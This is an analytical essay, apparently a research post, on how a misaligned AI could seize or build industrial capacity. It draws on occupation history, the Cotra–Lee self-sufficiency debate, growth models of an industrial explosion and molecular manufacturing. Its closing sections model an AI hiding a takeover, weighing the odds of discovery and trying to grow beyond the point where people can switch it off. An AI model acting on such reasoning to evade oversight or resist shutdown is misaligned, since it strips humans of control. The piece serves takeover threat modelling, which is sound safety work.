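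Russia's capture of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022 is a harsher example. Russian troops kept the Ukrainian staff at work, but by September all six reactors had stopped, and the plant supplied no electricity to the grid for at least the next three years. Thousands of its 11,000 staff left, shelling cut its power lines, and it lost its main source of cooling water when a dam collapsed. The war caused most of this, but an AI that seized industry openly might also have to fight one.

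### What would an AI share with an occupier?

An AI that controlled payment systems could do what Germany did in France, placing orders, paying the invoices and letting managers run their own plants. If it had captured a state, as in the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, it could raise the money through taxes. It could also watch workers more closely than any secret police, by reading their messages and checking their output. Brooks's difficulty with engineers would largely disappear if the AI understood engineering well enough to tell when one was stalling.

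An AI would have less control over food. If it ran supermarkets' ordering systems, it could stop deliveries to a town, but it could not stop a farmer from driving in with a lorry full of potatoes. The German occupiers of the Netherlands had soldiers and inspectors there and still missed a fifth of what farmers produced.

An AI without armed robots or human allies would also have no troops. It could threaten people in other ways, such as cutting off electricity, but a threat works only if people know that someone is making it, so a hidden intruder would have to reveal its presence. The owners could then take back their equipment by hand, as the Ukrainian grid companies did. Staying hidden also limits how much an intruder can take. Germany openly took over a third of France's output, while the hidden intruder considered earlier risked discovery by taking 1%.

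The French government probably helped the Germans most, because French officials were used to obeying its orders. An AI would need similar help from, for example, a government or a group of company managers who thought cooperating was safer than resisting. The human allies Karnofsky describes might fill this role in a small country, though they would have to command at least some of its police.

### An AI population without people

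An AI that was self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, able to survive and multiply without people, would not need to coerce anyone. It would first have to maintain the power supply, the buildings and the computers. It could run some extra copies of itself by making its software more efficient, but would eventually need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips and build more power stations. To keep growing, it would also have to find substitutes as materials ran short, which would take new science.

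Self-sufficiency depends on how much automation people have installed as well as on what AI can do. An AI that could run power stations through robots would not be self-sufficient if people still ran them all. Cotra expects chip makers and AI companies to close this gap quickly, because they would profit from automating their own production. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years.

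Cotra points out in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that removing the people from any major sector today would reduce its output to zero. A combine harvester, for example, greatly increases what a farmer can produce but harvests nothing without one. She defines "adequacy" as the point when machines alone could produce anything at all, "parity" as the point when losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" as the point when output would rise if the people left. A captor who lost the workers before adequacy would therefore be unable to produce anything with the machines it had taken.

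In her debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in Asterisk, Cotra said that AI would more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gave this less than a 10% chance of happening within twenty years. His median estimate was fifty years, with a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

### Hands and repair

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots are not very useful, but disagree about why. Cotra suspects that the main problem is software, as she thinks it was with self-driving cars. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with just enough force, a task that is harder for robots than dancing.

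Lee suggests that if robots were cheap and reliable but had poor hands, people could redesign other machines to suit them, perhaps with bigger knobs. This would be easier in a new factory than in a captured one, where the equipment was built for human hands.

His stronger argument is that robots are less durable than human bodies. A human body heals small injuries and can work for decades, while a robot may stop when a motor in its elbow wears out. A robot that goes back to the factory every week is a poor investment even if it works perfectly in between. Lee expects firms to keep using simpler machines for 95 to 99% of a job and a person for the rest. He estimates that it would take ten to twenty years to get from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable robots.

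Lee's doubts come partly from experience. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and expected them to spread everywhere. The company grew a great deal, but the robots spread less than he expected. The comparison is weaker for chip factories, where the rewards for automation could be much greater, though a chip factory is also a far harder place for robots to work.

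### Tacit knowledge

Suppose everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things like which settings keep a particular machine from spoiling its wafers. An AI that captured the factories without the workers would face the same problem.

Cotra replies that companies may already have trained AI on this knowledge by then, because automating the work was profitable. She also argues that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee agrees that firms will try to automate these jobs, but he doubts that doing so would raise production much, since factories have already automated most of their routine tasks.

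Firms usually transfer such knowledge by moving people. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC began building a factory in Arizona in 2021 and later postponed production, citing a shortage of skilled workers. It sent experienced technicians from Taiwan, and volume production began in late 2024. This took more than three years even with a willing owner, a working factory to copy and experts to ask.

An industrial process can depend on something its own workers do not know. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it wanted more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process and most of the experts had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the material did not come out right. They eventually discovered that the original recipe had depended on an impurity in one ingredient, which modern purification removed. An AI could not have learned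 this by training on interviews with the workers. Trial and error did find it, as Cotra would expect, but it took years.

### People with earpieces

Cotra asked Lee to consider a case between a full workforce and none, in which people with no special training wear cameras and earpieces while an AI watches what they see and tells them what to do. Lee thought this could become possible a decade or more before AI was fully self-sufficient, though he hoped people would not put up with it.

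Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people would be needed. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, but suggested that thousands might be enough if millions of robots did the rest of the work. Lee thought tens of millions more likely, because the jobs that robots cannot do are scattered across the world. For example, someone has to be at the mine in Chile when its machinery jams, and someone else has to crawl under a building to connect a cable.

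The number of people an AI needed would determine whether it had to run anything like an occupation. Paying ten thousand people $100,000 a year would cost $1 billion annually, less than the thieves took from Bybit, and an AI might find that many volunteers. Paying thirty million people $30,000 a year would cost $900 billion, so the AI would have to run a large economy or coerce a population.

An AI could tell a novice through an earpiece which valve to turn, but welding well takes practice that spoken instructions can't replace. Earpieces would therefore work best for jobs that mainly require knowing what to do.

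### Could one AI rebuild from salvage?

In a thought experiment by the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, everyone on Earth drops dead at once. One AI, as capable as John von Neumann, survives on a chip connected to a solar panel and can operate two robots remotely. Each time the robots scavenge another chip and solar panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also build more robots from scavenged parts and repair one another.

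Byrnes argues that such an AI would have plenty of time. Solar panels can last thirty years, and he thinks graphics chips could last for decades if the AI kept them cool and free of dust. Ordinary houses contain chips, and he estimates that data centres hold hundreds of millions more. Robots that students built for $20,000 can already vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal under remote control. Eventually the AI would have to make new chips, but it would not need today's supply chain, which firms have designed to minimise cost. It could draw circuits with electron beams, a method too slow for commercial mass production, and compensate by running millions of machines.

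A critic argued that robots and chips would stop working within weeks or months without human industry. When pressed on what would break, the critic named the power stations and said that grids would collapse within days, leaving the AI without electricity after two weeks at most. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel for this reason. Home solar systems often shut down when the grid does, but he thought a resourceful engineer could get round that with car batteries and common parts. The critic then conceded that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though slowly and painfully, and that it would threaten humanity's existence if its aims conflicted with ours.

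The critic did not concede that this would be quick, or that an AI would choose to start this way. The critic thought the hard part of a takeover was automating enough of the economy that people stop mattering. Byrnes had cited Stalin as someone who gained control of a country without superhuman abilities. The critic replied that Stalin used a position inside an existing party and never had to build a civilisation from nothing.

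Byrnes seems to be right about the chips. When Meta trained a language model on 16,384 Nvidia chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training roughly 200 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 8% a year. At that rate, an AI population running on a million chips would lose 80,000 a year, and a hundred million spares would last for centuries if they did not decay in storage.

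Supplying electricity would be harder than the story suggests. A rooftop panel produces perhaps 70 watts on average, counting nights and clouds, while one of the chips Meta used draws up to 700, so running one would take about ten panels and a battery. The critic also expected the first very capable AI systems to need more computing power than Byrnes assumes. A system that needed a modern 72-chip rack, which uses about 120 kilowatts, would take some 1,700 panels to run at full speed.

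The robots are the weakest part. Suppose each of the two breaks down at random about once a week, as in Lee's example, and the other takes a day to repair it. On average, it would take 35 days for both to be broken at the same time, leaving nothing to repair either. The AI's survival could then depend on whether it built a third and fourth robot in the first few weeks. If each robot broke down only once a year, the average wait would be 184 years.

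### How long would the power last?

The critic offered little evidence that grids would fail within days, but the estimate is plausible. In August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power after an alarm system failed and overloaded lines sagged into trees. The grid collapsed little more than an hour after the first serious line failures, even though operators were at their desks. Without staff, coal and gas plants would also run short of fuel or shut down after faults that workers normally fix. Some hydroelectric plants might run for longer if they could disconnect from the rest of the grid.

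Computers can last much longer than the grid that powers them. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container with 864 servers off the Orkney Islands and left it there for two years, with power and data arriving by cable. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate in a comparison group on land. But ordinary data centres depend on cooling equipment that needs maintenance, and they often store only enough diesel to run for a day or two. An AI in one of them would have to secure its own power before the workers left.

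## How fast could an AI build an industrial base of its own?

An AI that had taken over power stations or chip plants it could not maintain would have to replace them before they wore out. How soon it could do so depends on how fast machines can make more machines. A workshop with a lathe and a supply of steel can make most of the parts for a second lathe, and two lathes can then make most of the parts for two more in the same time. Suppose each dollar's worth of machines makes 70 cents' worth of new machines a year, while 10 cents' worth wears out. The stock then grows at 60% a year. If every new machine starts work as soon as it is built, the stock doubles about every 14 months and is about 400 times as large after ten years.

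Today's factories need human workers, who cannot be manufactured, so the factories do not multiply like this. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson estimates that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but extra machines are of little use without extra workers. Economists often model this with a formula such as Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 26% and leaves twice as many machines to repair. If machines can do all the work, L drops out and output is proportional to capital, so growth can continue until something else runs short. Hanson thinks such an economy could plausibly double every month or so.

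Plenty of output could be redirected to building new factories. Binder points out that Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and invest most of the rest in replacing worn-out equipment. Investing much more would be pointless today because nobody would be free to staff the new factories.

This kind of growth requires machines that can do nearly everything. The economists Jones and Tonetti call the tasks machines can't do "weak links", because the slowest of them limits total output. When they recalculate past growth as if no new tasks had been automated, productivity grows far more slowly, even though machines keep improving at the tasks they already do. Binder thinks a few such tasks would matter less than one might expect, because people who lost other jobs could do them. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more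 workers. That works for a country whose citizens are willing and able to learn the remaining jobs, but a single essential task that no machine can do would stop production for an AI with no human workers.

### From human hands to robot factories

In their Forethought research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as rough, Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to come in three stages. At first AI directs human workers, much like Cotra's people with earpieces. Then robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. In the last stage, machines too small to see do the building.

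Davidson and Hadshar estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. A forum summary of the paper predicts that this stage would take a few years. Advice from AI might make the average worker twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better planning might triple the output of the average firm, since top firms are about three times as productive as the mean. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI might double the manual workforce. Multiplying these gains gives a factor of twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round to ten.

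This looks too high. The first two gains overlap, since employing the best workers is part of what makes a firm a top firm. None of the three gains adds machines. Twice as many people can use the same car plant only by working extra shifts, and Binder's figures imply that running American plants round the clock would raise their output by less than half. Most of a tenfold gain would have to come from better methods or new plants.

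For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of how long a population of robots would take to double, one of them from national statistics. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they took about two years to produce value equal to their capital. Accounting for wages and the time it takes to build factories would lengthen the doubling time. Working at night would shorten it, and better management by AI would shorten it by a factor of two to four. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a year or less.

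Their other estimate starts from a single robot. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes the maker spreads the cost of its factory over many years. If the number of robots doubled every year, most factories would be new, and each would have to pay for itself much sooner. Building factories in a few weeks would also be extremely expensive. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to one or two years, though cheap AI engineers might shorten it to about one.

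Davidson and Hadshar trust the national statistics more, but that method is also flawed because it treats all factory output as if it could become a factory, and much of American manufacturing makes things like shampoo and breakfast cereal. It also leaves out mines and power stations. The main text of the note gives an initial doubling time of about a year, while the appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". The calculations are too rough to establish which estimate is better.

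Robots should then get cheaper as factories make more of them. If the cost of a robot halves, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Across the whole economy, production has to double about three times before costs halve. Davidson and Hadshar expect that halving the cost of robots will take between one and five doublings. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), give the example of solar panels. Their price has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976 while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold, so the price has halved for roughly every two doublings of capacity. But this took almost half a century, during which researchers in many fields were also improving the technology. A faster expansion might gain less from each doubling, unless AI did the research faster too.

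If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, the first three might take a year each, the next three six months each, and the next three three months each. The total time would approach six years as the doublings continued, so by this arithmetic the number of robots would be infinite after six years. In reality growth would have to stop at some limit, such as the energy available. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10^14 robots that each used as much energy as a human body. On the same learning curve, the doubling time would fall to a few hours before the robots reached that limit.

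Because such extrapolations are uncertain, Davidson and Hadshar use living things as a guide to the maximum speed. Rats can double in number in about six weeks, and fruit flies in days. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that duckweed can double its mass in less than 48 hours. These examples show that complicated objects can copy themselves quickly, but rats and flies eat proteins and sugars that other organisms have already made, while an industry has to start from ore. Duckweed is a fairer comparison because it grows from sunlight, air and dissolved minerals, but it produces only more duckweed, not the range of goods an industry has to make.

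### What every industry buys from every other

Binder's method accounts for the mines and power stations by using an input-output table, which lists what each industry in a country buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, covers electricity, ore and machining. The economist Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables list the machines and buildings that each industry owns. With both kinds of table, one can use John von Neumann's method to calculate the maximum rate at which an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

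A toy economy with two industries shows how this works. Its steel mill and machine workshop use the same kind of machine. Robots do all the work, ore is free, nothing wears out, and new machines start work at the end of the year.

| | Steel mill | Machine workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Materials it uses | Ore | 5 tonnes of steel for each new machine |
| What one machine makes in a year | 10 tonnes of steel | 2 new machines |

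Building a new machine takes six months of machine time in the workshop, and another six months in the mill to make the five tonnes of steel required. Each machine can therefore produce one more a year, so the maximum growth rate is 1/(1/2 + 5/10) = 1, or 100% a year. In an economy of 100 machines, 50 would make 500 tonnes of steel a year, and the other 50 would turn it into 100 new machines.

The economy can grow this fast only if it has the right mix of machines. Suppose it starts with 90 in the mill and 10 in the workshop. In the first year the workshop can make only 20 machines, however much steel there is. If all 20 go to the workshop, it has 30 machines and makes 60 more in the second year. If those also go to the workshop, each industry has 90, and the total then doubles every year. Steel output stays flat for the first three years and doubles in the fourth, so steel statistics alone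 would not show the earlier growth in machines.

An economy with many industries grows steadily when x = Ax + Dx + gBx. Here x lists each industry's output, A gives the materials each industry uses up, D gives the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B gives the equipment each industry needs. Von Neumann's maximum is the growth rate g at which the equation holds with every industry's output positive.

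Binder applied this method to the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, to estimate that a fully automated economy could double about once a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a technical series by Binder, shows how the result changes as the assumptions become more realistic. The growth rates below are for plants that run round the clock except during maintenance, and each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

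| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 85% | 10 months |
| Robots and computers replace the workers, at a price | 79% | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel need twice as much equipment | 70% | 12 months |
| New buildings wait six months, and new equipment one month, before they are useful | 59% | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 32% | 26 months |

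Replacing the workers makes little difference, because robots at $30,000 each are a small part of what the economy has to build. A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips raises the doubling time in the second row from 11 months to 18, so the series doesn't support the claim in Binder's article that such an increase would not significantly affect the growth rate.

Even if every building took two years to become useful, the economy would still double in about 17 months. Energy could be a bigger constraint. Building enough capital to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil, and an economy that ran on solar panels with four hours of battery storage would take about 18 months to double. One reader objected that four hours of storage could not provide reliable power, and Binder agreed, so doubling on solar power would probably take longer.

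One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that doubling the production of the most advanced chips every year would be the main bottleneck. Binder answered that chips make up only a small share of the capital the economy would need, but conceded that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry. The method can easily miss such a bottleneck because, in a table of dollar values, a $200 million machine that only one company can build looks the same as $200 million of ordinary machine tools.

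Another reader asked who would buy the products, since the economy could hardly keep doubling if nobody wanted a new car every other day. Someone replied that automated factories on an alien planet could keep doubling whether or not the native animals wanted the goods. This reply works better for an AI building an industry for its own purposes than for a consumer economy, because the AI would use the products itself.

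The existing economy, however, has the wrong mix of industries for the fastest growth. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing mix, and construction would have to rise from 5% to 20%. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models this shift year by year without letting living standards fall. Output from utilities, which Binder considers the best single measure of the economy's size, takes 2.4 years to double if plants run round the clock and 4.3 years if they keep their present hours. Construction delays and realistic saving raise the round-the-clock figure to four to five years. The next doubling takes roughly half as long. Robots multiply much faster, reaching about 20 million after four years and hundreds of millions after eight.

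Binder also tested whether the economy could grow faster by converting or scrapping existing buildings and equipment. This saved a few months at most. People were already using most of that capital for things they needed, and much of the rest was housing.

These are estimates of the fastest possible path. They count time only from the point when machines can do every job, and the model assumes that a planner with perfect foresight directs all investment, whereas real investors would build some of the wrong factories. On the other hand, Binder assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017, when firms designed them around human workers.

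The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* relaxes that assumption and estimates doubling times of four to eight months. Automated firms would not need offices, driver's cabs or personnel departments. They could also use cheaper equipment that wore out sooner, since building a machine to last thirty years is wasteful when the economy doubles every year. Some old methods would become attractive again. A 1947 steel mill used many more workers than a modern one but much less machinery per tonne of steel, which would be an advantage if the workers were cheap robots. By Binder's calculation, the American economy's maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947 because firms have replaced people with expensive machines.

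### Robot factories, gears and wartime production

Denain and Rivière's report for Epoch AI covers a much shorter period and only one product, robots. They suppose that at the end of 2027 robots suddenly become useful enough for demand to surge, and estimate how many the world could be making by the end of 2030.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Achievable yearly output by end of 2030 | Harder but plausible |
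|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years | No estimate | No estimate |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years | No estimate | No estimate |

The best precedents for such a surge come from wartime production. American fighter plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8 a year during it. For American tanks, the factor rose from 2.57 to 4.47, and for Soviet tanks from 1.32 to 1.91. Denain and Rivière conclude that sudden demand has typically multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. If sudden demand did the same for robots, factories could be making 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

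The wartime figures may overstate or understate how fast robot production could grow. Robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more than tanks, so investors might spend more on them. But wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks, and the companies already had the plants, the workers and most of the skills. American producers of synthetic rubber began with almost nothing and took four years to build an industry, even with enormous government funding.

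Counting the factories and parts gives a lower estimate. Tesla began trial production of cars in Shanghai eight months after breaking ground, and Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months if money were not a constraint. In most Western countries it would take two years or more, although converting an existing car plant might take only six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, and building those factories would take around 40,000 people.

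Most humanoid parts would not be in short supply. Factories already make about 7 billion cameras a year, so even a million humanoids would use a tiny fraction of them. The scarcest parts are precision gears called reducers, which let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb slowly and with more force. A typical humanoid in the report uses six reducers of one type and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first type and 2 million of the second each year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids. That is about thirty times as many humanoids as were made in 2025, but it assumes that nobody else gets any reducers. Robots with more dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers.

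The limit can rise, because making reducers does not require the extreme precision or clean rooms of a chip factory. Current expansion plans would roughly quadruple output by 2030, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise it 10- to 30-fold. But building the new gear and robot factories would take much of 2028, leaving about two years of fast production before the end of 2030.

### Why the estimates differ

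Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary managers, engineers and factory workers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build more robots. Binder assumes that machines already do every job. Even so, humanoid production grows faster in Denain and Rivière's forecast than the whole economy does in Binder's. Production rises from 16,000 humanoids a year to between 1.5 and 3 million by the end of 2030, which requires a doubling every eight to ten months.

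The humanoid industry can do this because it is tiny. It can buy steel, electricity and chips from an economy tens of thousands of times larger, and hire workers already trained by others. Once it became a large part of the economy, it would have to wait for mines and power stations to grow too. Hanson's doubling time of weeks to months is probably short for a similar reason, since it covers the capital that factories can make and not the whole chain of industries that supplies them.

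Denain and Rivière's figures are the better guide for the next few years because they are based on counts of existing parts and buildings. Binder's are more useful for a later period, when robots are common and can do nearly all the work. Davidson and Hadshar's figures for the more distant future, with doubling times of days or weeks, depend on learning curves continuing far beyond what any industry has experienced.

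None of these estimates measures how fast an AI could grow if it started alone with a small stock of machines. In Denain and Rivière's estimate, robot makers can buy from everyone else. Davidson and Hadshar expect existing factories and human workers to help build the first robots. Binder's maximum rate applies to an economy that buys nothing from outside, but that economy already has every industry in the right proportions. Binder's model of the path to that state starts with the entire American economy.

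An isolated AI would first have to grow large enough to have at least one of each kind of plant it needed. Electronics makes up about 6% of output in Binder's fastest-growing mix. If the smallest useful chip plant cost $20 billion, and electronics needed a similar share of the capital, a balanced economy around that plant would have roughly $300 billion of capital. An AI could start smaller by stockpiling chips or making cruder ones. But until it had a full set of industries, its growth would depend on how much it could buy, steal or salvage of what it could not make.

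### Could very small machines copy themselves faster?

A reader of the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* proposed making everything smaller to speed up growth and reduce the size of a full set of industries. The reader estimated that if the machines were a fifth of their usual size, the economy could double in about five weeks, and a small part of it could then make full-sized goods.

The idea rests on a scaling law under which a robot arm a tenth as long takes a tenth of the time to handle its own weight in parts. If the hand moves at a fixed speed, an arm half as long has half as far to go and makes twice as many moves per minute, so the number of moves per minute is proportional to 1/L, where L is the arm's length. If the parts shrink along with the arm, each has a mass proportional to L³, so the arm handles a mass proportional to L² every minute. The arm's own mass is proportional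 to L³, so the time it needs to handle that much mass is proportional to L. The reader acknowledged that ovens and electric motors do not follow this rule.

*Molecular manufacturing*, the atom-by-atom construction that Yudkowsky expected in the 2008 debate, takes this reasoning to its limit. The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in a 1959 lecture that nothing in the laws of physics prevents people from arranging atoms one by one. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, where he imagined a device of a billion atoms that could place a million atoms a second, and so copy itself in a thousand seconds, or about 17 minutes. After ten hours, one device would have become 69 billion. If they consisted mostly of carbon, they would weigh about a milligram in total, and eight hours later, a tonne.

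An AI with such a device could start with almost no industry. It would need a laboratory to make the first one, a supply of chemicals and a source of energy.

Energy needs would slow the growth considerably. Making common metals and plastics takes about 50 megajoules per kilogram, so growing from half a tonne to a tonne in 17 minutes would require 25 megawatts, the output of a small power station. Solar-powered machines would grow more slowly still. A square metre of sunny ground receives about 17 megajoules a day, and machines that captured a fifth of it could make about 70 grams of new material a day. They could double daily if they formed a film as thin as a plastic bag. Even so, a daily doubling would be hundreds of times faster than anything in Binder's tables.

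The main dispute is whether such machines can exist. The best evidence for Drexler's side is living cells. A ribosome is a molecular machine that assembles proteins by following instructions, and a bacterium full of ribosomes can copy itself in less than an hour. Drexler argued that engineers could also build with stiff, diamond-like materials that cells cannot make.

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected in 2001 that a machine cannot pick up individual atoms and put them in place. Controlling a chemical reaction, he said, means controlling all the atoms around it, and there isn't room for that many mechanical fingers because the fingers are themselves made of atoms. Many atoms would also stick to the fingers and could not be released. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold reactive molecules in position and let ordinary chemistry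 form the bonds, much as enzymes already do. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as silicon or steel.

Drexler seems to have had the stronger argument about fingers. Smalley's second point is harder to dismiss, because enzymes prove only that molecular machines made of soft materials can work in water, while Drexler needs stiff ones that work in a vacuum.

The physicist Richard Jones has raised objections about that gap. At this scale, heat keeps everything shaking, so an arm must be very stiff to hold its position. Small pieces of diamond-like material may not keep their designed shape, because atoms at a surface tend to rearrange themselves. Sliding parts might lose much more energy to friction than Drexler calculated. The machinery would also need protection from stray molecules while taking in material. Cells make use of these conditions, since their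 parts are floppy and sticky and the shaking brings them together. Jones thinks engineers are more likely to succeed by imitating cells than by shrinking a factory.

None of this shows that molecular manufacturing is impossible. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might eventually be, and recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experimental demonstrations.

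A few experiments have moved individual atoms into place, but they are a long way from a machine that copies itself. In 1989 scientists at IBM used a microscope's needle to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials, which took about a day. At that speed, placing a billion atoms would take 78,000 years. The xenon atoms were also only resting on a cold metal surface. In 2003 researchers in Japan used mechanical force to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, which is closer to what Drexler had in mind.

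Accuracy would have to improve as well as speed. If a machine made of a billion atoms copied itself with one atom in a million misplaced, each copy would contain about a thousand errors. At one error per billion atoms, about 37% of the copies would be perfect. A good design could tolerate some errors, as cells do, but nobody knows how many. Engineers would have to find out by building the parts and seeing which ones failed.

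Yudkowsky and others who expect rapid progress think a much more intelligent AI could do most of this work by calculation. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that thinking accounts for 70% of the inputs to research, and laboratory work and equipment for the other 30%. In their model, making research ten times faster without adding equipment takes about 80 times as much thinking, compared with about 22 times if equipment did not matter. An AI population of many millions could supply either amount.

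But that model assumes that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. This is reasonable when theory already predicts the results fairly well, but less so when the theory itself is in doubt, as it is for friction and surfaces in machines that nobody has built. If the work required 300 rounds of experiments, each taking a week and depending on the results of the last, it would take nearly six years, however quickly the AI thought between rounds. If better calculations reduced the number to 30, it would take seven months. Nobody knows which is closer to the real number, and an AI might not know until it had done the first few rounds.

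## Which route is quicker, and how could they be combined?

The faster an AI's own factories multiply, the less it gains by capturing existing infrastructure. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate how much less. The model includes only robots and assumes they can do every job, including making more robots.

If an AI's robot population doubles every d years, growing from K₀ robots to K takes d × log₂(K/K₀) years. Capturing enough robots to start with m times as many therefore saves d × log₂(m) years, whether the AI needs a million robots or a billion.

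An AI that captures 1,000,000 robots is about ten doublings ahead of one that starts with 1,000 of its own. That is a lead of ten years if the number of robots doubles every year, but only ten months if it doubles every month.

Losing half of the captured robots in a struggle would set the AI back one doubling, and losing 90% would set it back about 3.3. An AI that captured a million robots and lost 900,000 would still be more than six doublings ahead of the AI with 1,000, so even a very destructive capture could be worthwhile.

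Capture also takes time. Sandworm spent 19 months preparing its first power cut in Ukraine, and capturing a million robots might take as long. An AI that started with about a thousand robots would need ten doublings to build a million. If robots doubled every year, building would take ten years, and capture would be more than eight years quicker. If they doubled every month, building would take ten months, and capture would be nine months slower. The two routes would take equally long if the doubling time were just under two months.

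An AI could keep building its own infrastructure while it prepared to capture what already exists. If its 1,000 robots doubled every month, it would have 524 million after 19 months, and capturing a million more would add only 0.2%. If they doubled every year, it would have only 3,000 by then, and capturing a million would multiply its stock more than 300 times. For an AI that does both, the main drawback of attempting a capture is that people might discover the attempt and shut down the AI's own factories too.

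### Adding the risk of discovery

If people have a chance p of discovering the AI in any month, its chance of staying hidden for n months is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose it needs a million robots before people lose the power to switch it off, and that discovery before then ends the attempt. A robot company that an AI secretly controls might look like any other, so suppose the risk of discovery while building is 1% a month. Suppose also that preparing to hijack a million robots takes 19 months, with a 10% risk of discovery each month.

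| Doubling time | Months needed to build | Chance of building undiscovered | Chance of taking over undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 240 | 9% | 14% |
| 1 year | 120 | 30% | 14% |
| 6 months | 60 | 55% | 14% |
| 1 month | 10 | 90% | 14% |

With a doubling time of two years, taking over is quicker and more likely to succeed. With one year, taking over is still more than eight years quicker, but building is twice as likely to succeed. With one month, building is quicker and more likely to succeed. On these assumptions, an AI would have to choose between the quicker route and the one more likely to succeed whenever the doubling time was between about two months and twenty months. Binder's estimates for a fully automated economy mostly fall in that range.

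The result is sensitive to the monthly risks. If the monthly risk of preparing a takeover were 5% instead of 10%, the takeover's chance of success would rise to 38%, which is higher than the chance for building in the one-year row.

Figures on real intrusions suggest a higher risk than either. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), a report by Google's security company on the break-ins it investigated in 2025, gives 14 days as the median time that intruders went undetected. If the chance of discovery were the same every day, it would be 77% over a month. Endigest's AI-written summary of the report gives an average of 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who take computing jobs under false names. If that average is a median, the same calculation gives a risk of about 16% a month and a 4% chance that an intruder would last 19 months.

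These rates are probably too high for a careful AI, because they leave out intruders nobody has found and include many criminals who reveal themselves on purpose by demanding a ransom. Sandworm lasted 19 months, even though the power companies had seen signs of it.

The 1% monthly risk of discovery for building is probably too low, because an industry gets harder to overlook as it grows. With yearly doublings, the AI would own more than 100,000 robots for the last 40 months of its ten years. If the risk rose to 5% a month for that period, its chance of finishing undiscovered would fall from 30% to 6%. But a company that legally owned its factories would not lose them on the day someone became suspicious, whereas an intruder might.

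### Mixed hauls, trade and growing rivals

Real machines depend on one another, so a captured stock can be worth much less than its size suggests. The world has fewer than two humanoids for every hundred industrial robots, most of which are arms fixed to the floor. A million captured robots in that proportion would include about 20,000 that could walk around. If each of these could supply and repair ten arms, 780,000 arms would stand idle, leaving 220,000 working robots and setting the AI back by about two doublings. The AI could catch up by making mobile robots first, but without a source of chips, its stock would stop growing once the spare chips ran out.

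Supply chains make this worse. If a robot factory relied on twenty other plants, and the AI kept each of them running 95% of the time, all twenty would be running at the same time only 36% of the time. Stockpiles of parts would help with short stoppages but not with a plant that never restarted.

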